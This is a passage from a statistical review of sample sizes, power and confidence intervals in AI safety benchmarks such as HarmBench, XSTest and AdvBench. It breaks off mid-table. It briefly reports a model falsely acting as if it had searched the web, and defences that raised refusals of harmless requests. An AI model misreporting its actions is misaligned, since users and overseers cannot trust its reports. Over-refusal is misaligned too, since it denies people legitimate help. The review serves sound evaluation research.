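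|---|---|---|---|
| Subset used in a paper | 40 | 13% | under 10% |
| Subset used in several papers | 50 | 16% | under 10% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 100 | 27% | under 10% |
| Subset used in a paper | 159 | 40% | under 10% |
| XSTest, harmful | 200 | 48% | under 10% |
| XSTest, harmless | 250 | 57% | under 10% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 66% | 11% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77% | 13% |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 81% | 14% |
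| AdvBench | 520 | 87% | 15% |
| CoCoNot, harmless | 1,306 | over 99% | 32% |
| CoCoNot, harmful | 3,528 | over 99% | 68% |
| AILuminate, official | 12,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

Pairing the two models' results on each prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the riskier model also fails on half of the prompts that the safer model fails on, 306 prompts give 80% power to detect the fall from 10% to 5%, so StrongREJECT would be just large enough. If it fails on all of them, 149 prompts are enough, but JailbreakBench is still too small. Detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 1,562 prompts even with this complete overlap, and only CoCoNot's harmful prompts and AILuminate exceed that number.

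The formula overstates the power of the smallest sets in the last column. With 100 prompts per model, the expected failure counts are 1 and 0.5, and calculating the power from the possible outcomes gives about 1%.

Testers who use the same benchmark may run different numbers of prompts. Beyer and colleagues report that HarmBench has 400 prompts, while Xie and colleagues report 510, and one of Beyer and colleagues' experiments uses only the 300 that do not concern copyright. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in one list and 346 in the other. Testers can get more prompts by merging benchmarks, but they have to remove duplicates first, since JailbreakBench, for example, overlaps with AdvBench.

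Tests on single topics have much less power than tests on the whole benchmark. With ten prompts per topic, as in SORRY-Bench, a paired mid-p test can reach significance only if one model fails on at least five more prompts than the other. AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category give 99% power to detect a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, but only about 25% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

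### Kaur's audit of eight suites

Kaur ran a similar check on eight widely used test suites, with 8,000 simulated comparisons for each combination of suite size and harm rates. Power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% ranged from 14.9% for XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. HarmBench reached 18.7% and AdvBench 22.6%. When the harm rate halved from 8%, four of the eight suites had at least 80% power.

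Kaur's figures are higher than those in the table because the simulations used a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, the range for a halving from 1% would be roughly 9% to 47%. By the formula, detecting a fall from 8% to 4% takes about 433 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 549 with a two-sided one. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is enough for the one-sided test but slightly too few for the two-sided one.

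Kaur took the assumed harm rates in these calculations from published estimates and applied them to every suite, so the number of prompts is the only input that differs between suites. Kaur also acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest's harmless prompts measure over-refusal, so a "harm rate" of 1% has no direct meaning for them. SafetyBench, the best-powered suite in the audit, is a multiple-choice test, so the model never has to write a harmful answer. The 2,100 questions in the audit are a Chinese subset from which SafetyBench's makers removed items with highly sensitive keywords. Kaur's percentages are best read as describing the suites' sample sizes, not their quality.

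A benchmark's power to detect a change can depend more on the model's assumed failure rate than on the number of prompts. Xie and colleagues collected published scores for the same models on several benchmarks. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, complied with 13.9% of the requests in SORRY-Bench but had a failure rate of only 0.8% on HarmBench. If a new version halved both rates, 440 SORRY-Bench prompts would detect the change 92% of the time, while 400 HarmBench prompts would detect it only 11% of the time.

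Part of that advantage comes from SORRY-Bench counting requests as unsafe even when most models answer them. Requests for legal advice are one example, which most of the models tested by Xie and colleagues answer. Including requests that many developers allow can give a benchmark more power, but a fall in its score may then have little to do with serious harm.

### Why papers use so few prompts

Jailbreak tests take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt with its default settings. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, needs up to 60 responses each from the target and attacking models, and a judge must then label them. Researchers with limited compute therefore test on 40, 50 or 100 prompts.

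Small subsets also make more work for other researchers. Researchers often do not explain how they chose their prompts, so anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun the earlier methods on a common set. Beyer and colleagues propose that new benchmarks include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They admit that this could backfire if reviewers start to accept results from the small subset.

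The same reason for using few prompts does not apply to over-refusal tests, which need only one response per prompt. XSTest is small mainly because researchers wrote its unambiguous prompts by hand. Larger sets often contain prompts that are too easy or not clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues recommend extending XSTest or using CoCoNot's 1,306 harmless prompts, which researchers had not yet used to evaluate defences at the time of their paper.

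Two recent papers show how small samples affect results. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tested a "harness", a layer of safety instructions and filters around an unmodified model, on 25 prompts from each of six benchmarks. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the harness raised the unsafe rate on attack prompts from 8.0% to 13.3%. It fixed four failures and caused ten new ones (p = 0.18). A test planned to detect a rise of that size would need about 530 attack prompts with the harness and another 530 without it, if the two sets of prompts were separate. Khan and colleagues report the rise as non-significant but note that it appeared on every harmful-request benchmark, which is a sensible way to treat a possible loss of safety.

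In a later round, they ran six models on 225 attack prompts and reported significant improvements for the two with the highest unsafe rates, 12.9% and 10.2% without the harness. They conclude that the harness helps most where the underlying model is weakest. That may be true, but the test also has the most power for those models. With a different set of 225 prompts for each version, the test would detect a halving from 12.9% about 64% of the time and a halving from 4% only 24% of the time. Even if the harness halved every model's unsafe rate, significant results would mostly appear for the least safe models.

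*Safety Game* (2025) reports a similar problem on HHH, a set of 221 questions about helpful, honest and harmless answers. The paper proposes a method for making a model's responses safer without retraining it. With one Llama 2 model, the method was right on 23 questions that a rival method got wrong, and wrong on 38 that the rival got right. That is a deficit of nearly 7 percentage points, but p is 0.07 and the 95% interval runs from almost no difference to a deficit of about 14 points. The paper sensibly does not claim superiority on HHH. But it treats the results on its smaller benchmarks as evidence that helpfulness did not suffer, which is a non-inferiority claim and needs a different test.

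Confidence intervals show these limits. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation and reported an interval for every score. On XSTest's 250 harmless questions, the intervals extend 3 to 6 points either way, and Ma and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps between methods. They accept that their defence makes models refuse more, since one Qwen3 model's benign refusal rate rose from 7.2% to 26.4%. XSTest easily shows a rise of 19 points, although it is too small to separate 8% from 10%.

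### o1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Beyer and colleagues examine a well-known claim from a 2024 OpenAI paper that reasoning models such as o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and also refused fewer harmless ones. The public evidence came from two of the sets in the table, StrongREJECT and XSTest. The paper showed these results in a chart, so Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring pixels.

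| | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, 313 harmful | 274 | 247 | 8.6 pp | 2.8 to 14.4 pp | 0.004 |
| XSTest, 250 harmless | 232 | 222 | 4.0 pp | −1.1 to 9.1 pp | 0.12 |

The claim holds only if both differences are real, but the StrongREJECT difference alone is statistically significant. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public data do not establish a simultaneous improvement. A test designed to detect a 4-point gap at these refusal rates would need about 816 harmless prompts per model, more than three times as many as XSTest has. CoCoNot's harmless set would be large enough.

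However, their tests treat the two models as if they had answered separate prompts, when both answered the same ones. A paired test could change the XSTest result. o1 wrongly refused 18 questions and Claude 28. If the models disagreed on 20 questions, with Claude alone refusing 15 and o1 alone refusing 5, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.04. If they disagreed on 22, split 16 to 6, it gives p = 0.052. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level only if the models disagreed on 20 questions or fewer.

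For that to happen, at least 13 of the 18 questions that o1 wrongly refused must also be among Claude's 28. If the models' errors were unrelated, they would share about two. Some overlap is likely, because XSTest uses questions designed to mislead models in particular ways, but 13 out of 18 is a lot for models from different companies. The mid-p version allows 24 disagreements, which requires 11 shared refusals. The per-prompt answers would show how many refusals the models share, but they are unpublished.

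The StrongREJECT difference is statistically significant regardless of how many prompts both models failed on. o1 failed on 39 prompts and Claude on 66. Even if they never failed on the same prompt, the exact paired test gives p of about 0.01, and any shared failures make p smaller. This holds only for the automated labels, since human labels reduced the gap to 2 points.

Beyer and colleagues stress that the OpenAI paper's overall conclusion remains well supported, because the company also tested the models on larger internal datasets. They object that outsiders have only the public datasets for their own comparisons.

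### Toxicity tests

RealToxicityPrompts has about 100,000 prompts, so it is usually large enough. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. From that rate, a comparison using 100,000 prompts per model can detect a change of about 0.6 percentage points. A tester who runs 1,000 prompts per model to save money can detect only a change of about 6 points or more. Detecting a fall from 48% to 46% takes nearly 10,000 prompts per model.

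The number of continuations per prompt is the harder problem. To calculate expected maximum toxicity, a common measure, the tester generates several continuations per prompt, keeps the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averages these scores over all the prompts. Each additional continuation can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the result depends on how many the tester generates.

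Suppose each continuation has a 2% chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0.1. The same model's expected maximum toxicity is then 0.12 with one continuation per prompt, 0.25 with 10, 0.42 with 25, and 0.79 with 100. If one paper uses 10 continuations and another uses 25, their scores are not comparable. Adding prompts would make the estimated difference more precise, but it would not remove the bias caused by the different numbers of continuations.

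The measure also depends on how a model's toxic texts are spread across the prompts. A second model might always produce a toxic text for 2% of the prompts and never for the rest. The toxic fraction is 2% for both models. With 25 continuations per prompt, the first model produces at least one toxic text for about 40% of prompts, and the second for only 2%. Expected maximum toxicity is 0.42 for the first and 0.12 for the second. A user who sends one request faces the same average risk with either model, but a user who keeps regenerating the answer is much more likely to see something toxic from the first.

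Generating more continuations per prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a change in rare toxicity, but it may not reduce the total number of continuations. Suppose the chance that a continuation is toxic falls from 0.1% to 0.05% and is the same for every prompt. Detecting this fall with one continuation per prompt takes about 47,000 prompts per model. With 25 continuations per prompt, and a prompt counted as a failure if any of them is toxic, it takes about 1,900 prompts, which is still about 47,000 continuations. Needing fewer prompts is useful if good prompts are scarce. Repetition helps less if the toxic continuations come from only a few prompts.

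### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

Low power causes problems even when a result is significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes two of these problems in natural language processing research. A significant result can overstate the true effect, which is a magnitude error, or have the wrong direction, which is a sign error.

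Both errors come from the threshold for significance. In the running example of 10% against 5% on 100 prompts per model, only gaps above about 7 points are significant, and those gaps average about 9.5 points, nearly twice the true gap of 5 points. With AdvBench's 520 prompts per model and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a significant improvement would average about 1.3 points, while the true improvement is 0.5 points.

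Sign errors are rare in those examples but become common when the true difference is very small. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 9%, again with 100 prompts per model. The power is about 6%, barely more than the false positive rate, and roughly a quarter of the significant results would favour the *less* safe model. An observed gap must exceed 8 points to be significant, so every significant result would exaggerate the true 1-point difference at least eightfold.

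Card and colleagues looked for this problem in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that researchers used at the time to rank models. Its WNLI test had 147 examples and a minimum detectable effect of 5.3 points, while papers that claimed a new record reported an average improvement of 1.7 points. On SST-2, with 1,821 examples, the minimum detectable effect was 1.0 point and the average claimed improvement was 0.6. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test data. Card and colleagues used estimates of how often the models agreed to calculate that about half of the claimed improvements would have been significant.

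Selective publication makes the exaggeration worse. If ten groups test the same mildly useful defence on 100 prompts and only those with significant results write papers, every published estimate will be too high. Card and colleagues therefore warn that a significant improvement on a small benchmark may shrink on new data of the same kind.

### When 50 prompts are enough

Beyer and colleagues also argue that a small dataset can show a large enough effect with far fewer resources. They cite a paper that used 50 prompts and achieved very high success rates with attacks tailored to each model.

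If an attack succeeds on 50 of 50 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 93% to 100%, so 50 prompts are enough to show that the model is vulnerable to requests of that kind. If the best earlier attack succeeded on 15 of the same 50, the sample is also large enough to show that the new attack is more effective.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows where this stops working. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models, using a subset of 50 AdvBench requests that earlier researchers had chosen to remove near-duplicates. One of their three judges was a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The table shows the two highest scores for each target model, based on that judge's labels.

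| Target model | Highest score | Second-highest score | Smallest possible p, exact paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 50 of 50, persuasion | 32 of 50, two attacks tied | 0.000008 |
| Llama 2 | 15 of 50, nested fiction | 11 of 50, persuasion | 0.125 |
| Qwen3 | 25 of 50, nested fiction | 23 of 50, genetic search | 0.5 |

On Vicuna, persuasion succeeded on all 50 requests, so the only discordant requests are the 18 on which the runner-up failed, and all 18 favour persuasion. This is enough to calculate the p-value exactly without the per-prompt results, and the difference is significant. On Llama 2 and Qwen3, the difference between the top two attacks would not be significant however their successes overlapped across the same 50 requests.

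Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and they warn that the attacks had different budgets. Persuasion, for instance, had five attempts per request, while the genetic search submitted one final response. The tiny p-value for Vicuna shows that the two procedures gave different results, but some of the gap may come from the extra attempts.

A paired result with a net gap of fewer than six prompts can never be significant under the exact McNemar test, which needs at least six discordant prompts even when they all go in one direction. Six prompts is 12 percentage points on a 50-prompt benchmark and about 1.2 points on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A larger gap may still fail the test if the models often disagree in both directions.

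Small sets are least useful for comparing models that are already fairly safe, because there is little room for improvement. Suppose the old model fails on 10% of prompts. Even if the new one never fails, the mid-p test with 50 prompts would detect the improvement only 57% of the time, because the old model must fail at least five times for the result to be significant. With 50 separate prompts per model, the test would have 80% power to detect an increase only if the unsafe rate rose from 10% to about 32% or more.

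Beyer and colleagues also mention, as an argument for small sets, that 100 carefully selected questions can closely approximate a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions. Such a selection could save money in tests of general ability, but it is less promising for measuring rare failures. If a model fails on 1% of a large set, a representative sample of 100 prompts contains about one failure. A sample chosen to contain more failures would have to be based on which prompts earlier models failed.

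## Reporting a test with few or no harmful outputs

A fairly safe model may give no unsafe responses on a benchmark. The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is then zero, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the tester knew the true rate exactly. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the problem on a 20-question test of tool use, where some of the usual intervals had no width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

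Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests of 100 questions on models whose true scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The nominal 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. It contains the true rate much less often when that rate is low. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, about 37% of tests with 100 prompts will have no failures, and the interval will contain the true rate only 63% of the time.

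The full title of their paper limits the warning to tests with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". That threshold is too low for rare failures, because the interval's reliability depends more on the number of failures than on the number of prompts. With 2,000 prompts and a true rate of 0.05%, the expected number of failures is again one, and the interval again contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

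### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval contains every candidate for the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. It calculates the standard error from each candidate rate, so its width doesn't shrink to zero even when no outputs are harmful. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as extreme as the observed one in the same direction would have a probability below 2.5%.

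A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible and k of n responses were unsafe, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

| 95% interval for the unsafe rate | 0 unsafe in 100 | 1 unsafe in 100 | 5 unsafe in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.7% to 9.3% |
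| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 2.2% to 11.2% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary. In this example the three intervals hardly differ, and any would be fine for a general report.

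Clopper-Pearson seems better than Wilson's method for supporting a claim that the unsafe rate is below some limit, because its error rate never exceeds the stated one. With no failures in 100 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 3.0% by Clopper-Pearson and 2.6% by Wilson's method. A model with a true rate of 2.7% would have no failures in 6.5% of such tests, so Wilson's limit would be too low for that model more often than the permitted 5%.

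A tester can say that the rate has a 95% probability of lying inside a 95% Bayesian interval. Many readers wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. But when a test finds no failures, the prior strongly affects the Bayesian interval. For 0 failures in 100, the uniform prior gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 2.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives about 1.9%. A tester who uses a Bayesian limit should therefore choose the prior before the test and name it in the report.

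### The rule of three

If each response has a probability p of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance that n responses are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n prompts produces no harmful outputs, the rule of three puts the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful-output rate at about 3/n. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the difference is negligible above about 30 prompts. Kaur calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. Zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%, or one in 701.

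The tester can use another confidence level by replacing 0.05 in the equation, an option that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small early trials of medical treatments. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. The rule also extends to small counts above zero. At 95% confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three, so one failure in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.91%.

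Drug researchers use the rule to plan studies as well as to report them. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a population anyway, so they added a comparison group. Planning for zero failures is similarly of little use to a safety tester when some failures are likely.

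The upper limit bounds the rate of harmful outputs but does not estimate it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that first appear after a drug is on sale. This can make an effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. Similarly, an upper limit of 0.57% does not mean that the model fails once in 174 prompts. A smaller benchmark would have given the same model a higher limit.

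### False certification

The same equation also gives the chance of what Kaur calls false certification, where a test misses a problem. A model with true harm rate p produces no harmful output in n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and the 520 prompts in AdvBench, this is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
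| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, the tester needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) prompts, rounded up, where p is the failure rate to be ruled out. That is 299 prompts for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model, so a benchmark can be too small to rank two models but large enough to show that one of them fails less than 1% of the time.

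The calculation requires independent trials, but prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a test with no harmful outputs more likely at any given harm rate. The tester must also fix the sample size before seeing any outcomes, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same figure of 2,995 for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. A tester who stops early because the results look good needs a different method.

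The scoring rule must stay fixed too, because the harm rate depends on it. A stricter judge counts more outputs as harmful, and the resulting higher rate takes fewer prompts to rule out. But if a tester finds one harmful output in 520 and decides after the test that it was acceptable, the upper limit drops from 0.91% to 0.57% although the model has not changed.

When a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. Similar questions apply to a jailbreak test with only one simple attempt per request.

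### How much a clean result should change beliefs

The 59.4% figure is easy to misread as the probability that a model with no failures has a harm rate of 0.1%. That probability also depends on how plausible the rate was before the test. Kaur separates the two with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose the true harm rate is either p or half of p. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is

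Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ,

and multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.073. If the two rates were equally plausible at first, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

One failure in n prompts has the likelihood ratio

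Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The factor of 2 appears because each prompt is twice as likely to fail at the higher rate. The other factor represents the remaining prompts, which all passed. The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into changes in the odds.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 6.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
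| 0.5% or 0.25% | 3.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.5 times in favour of the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.95 times in favour of the higher rate |

Kaur concludes that observing no failures is stronger evidence than observing one when harm is common, and weaker when harm is rare. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a harm rate of about 0.133%. This rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

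The finding is correct but less surprising than it sounds. If the higher rate is 1%, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. Zero failures and one failure favour different rates only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. Between 0.133% and 0.27%, zero failures is the stronger evidence, but both results are weak evidence. If the higher rate is 0.2%, for example, zero failures favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.7, and one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.2.

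The strength of evidence required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks a higher and a lower failure rate equally likely. The test result must then be at least 100 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. If the lower rate is half the higher, Kaur's formula gives 915 prompts without a failure for a higher rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Requiring 299 prompts without a failure keeps the chance of certifying a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%, but that result is only about 4.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, because a model with the lower rate would also often fail at least once.

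Better attacks can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds shift by a factor of 9 towards the model being acceptable. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To judge how much evidence a failed campaign provides, the tester therefore needs to know how often it succeeds against a model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories almost never publish this figure.

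### Testing whether a dangerous capability is absent

Developers also use clean results to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats this as an upper-bound claim, in which the tester uses n independent trials to try to show that the model's true success rate is below a threshold p₀.

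*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) makes this kind of claim about false alarms in an evaluation method rather than harmful outputs. In a control condition with nothing to find, none of 20 components triggered the method's detection rule. The upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate was 13.9%, so the result passed the 20% tolerance set in advance but would have failed a 10% tolerance.

A test can also fail to clear a model whose true rate of harmful outputs is below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves, which show how often a test clears a model at each true rate. The figures below are for a 1% threshold and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

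| Trials | Successes allowed | Power if the true rate is 0.5% | Power if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99% |

With 299 trials, a single success fails the model. A developer who expects a true rate well below the threshold can plan a small test, but if the true rate is half the threshold, it takes around 2,000 trials to show reliably that it is below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little power at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

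Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential version based on the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the tester compares a true rate of 0.1% with the 1% threshold and declares the capability absent when the results are 20 times more probable under the lower rate. Each unsuccessful trial multiplies the ratio by about 1.009, so the test ends after 332 trials if none succeeds. One success divides the ratio by 10, which cancels about 254 unsuccessful trials. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 473 to have at least 80% power at a true rate of 0.1%. They report that the sequential test uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

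A low success rate does not prove that the model lacks the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. The statistical test bounds only how often the model succeeds with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the tester used. A better method may succeed far more often. Kaur notes that one reproduced success shows that the model has the capability, but failed attempts, however many, cannot show that every method would fail.

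*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) studies when tests on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. When the claim must hold in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how spread out those environments are.

### From test prompts to deployment

An upper limit of 0.57% applies to prompts like those in the test. To estimate failures in use, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests. At the 0.57% limit, a million requests of the tested kind would produce up to 5,700 failures. If only one real request in 1,000 were of that kind, there would be up to about six. Both calculations assume real requests are no more likely to cause a failure than the test prompts.

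Without such an assumption, a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow. A driver in a snowy region could meet snow on nearly every trip. If a condition that triggers unsafe behaviour appears in one test prompt in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it. A benchmark of 520 prompts has a 5% chance. A model could pass that benchmark and still fail on 20% of real requests, if the condition were that common in deployment and always led to harm. Srivastava's results describe the worst case that a clean test cannot exclude, not how models usually behave.

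Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from ordinary users. Prompts within the benchmarks had a text similarity of about 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the user queries. Because the queries weren't attacks, the low similarity doesn't show that the benchmarks imitate real attacks poorly. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with.

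Testing on real conversations can reduce the mismatch. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the predicted rates of 20 types of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

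That error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, which a confidence interval for the simulated rate does not cover. The sample size still limits what such a test can find. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test with no harmful replies by estimating each prompt's probability of producing one, rather than recording only whether a reply was harmful. This probability may be small but above zero. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000,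 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Kaur's limits on what a clean result can show do not apply directly to this method, because it uses more than a count of zero. But the forecast depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the tested range, and Jones and colleagues warn that the forecast is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. They also assume that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution.

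## Counting independent observations

The sample-size calculations above treat every prompt as an independent observation. But many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, and testers often collect several responses to each prompt. The number of independent observations can then be much smaller than the number of responses. How much smaller depends on where the variation in the score comes from.

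| Source of variation | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Other suitable prompts would have been easier to refuse | More prompts |
| Families of similar prompts | 25 requests share one role-play template | More families |
| Randomness in responses | The model refuses once and complies the next time | More responses per prompt, or more prompts |
| Randomness in the attack | The search for a jailbreak string starts from another random point | More runs of the whole attack |
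| Training seed | Retraining with other random starting weights gives a slightly different model | More training runs |

Suppose an attack run produces one string of characters, which the tester appends to all 500 requests. An unlucky string lowers the chance of success on every request. If the true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the choice of 500 requests adds a standard error of 2.2 points, the total standard error is about 5.5 points. Adding more requests could never reduce it below 5 points, but running the attack five times on the same requests would reduce it to about 3.2.

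Kaur makes a similar point about human red-teamers. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with another person or seed and no information shared between the two.

### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has families of m prompts. Each prompt's score has variance σ², and any two scores in the same family have correlation ρ. The variance of a family's total score is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

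mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With unrelated prompts it would be mσ². The correlation therefore inflates the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The correlation ρ is also the share of the total variance that lies between families. Every prompt counts as an independent observation when ρ is 0, and each family counts as only one observation when ρ is 1.

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. In Kaur's example, a benchmark has 25 prompts per template and ρ is 0.1, so the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. A benchmark of 500 prompts from 20 such templates has an effective sample size of about 147, or 29% of the nominal sample. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes 432 unrelated prompts per model, so it would take about 1,470 of these templated prompts per model if each model answered its own set.

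Writing more prompts from the same templates helps little, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of families divided by ρ, or 200 in this example. The full variance of a score shows why. With F families, m prompts per family and K responses per prompt, it is

σ²_family / F + σ²_prompt / (Fm) + σ²_response / (FmK).

Suppose the unsafe rate is 10%, so the total variance of one response is 0.09. With ρ = 0.1, differences between families account for 0.009 of this. Suppose differences between prompts within a family account for another 0.041, and randomness in the responses for the remaining 0.040.

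| Design | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
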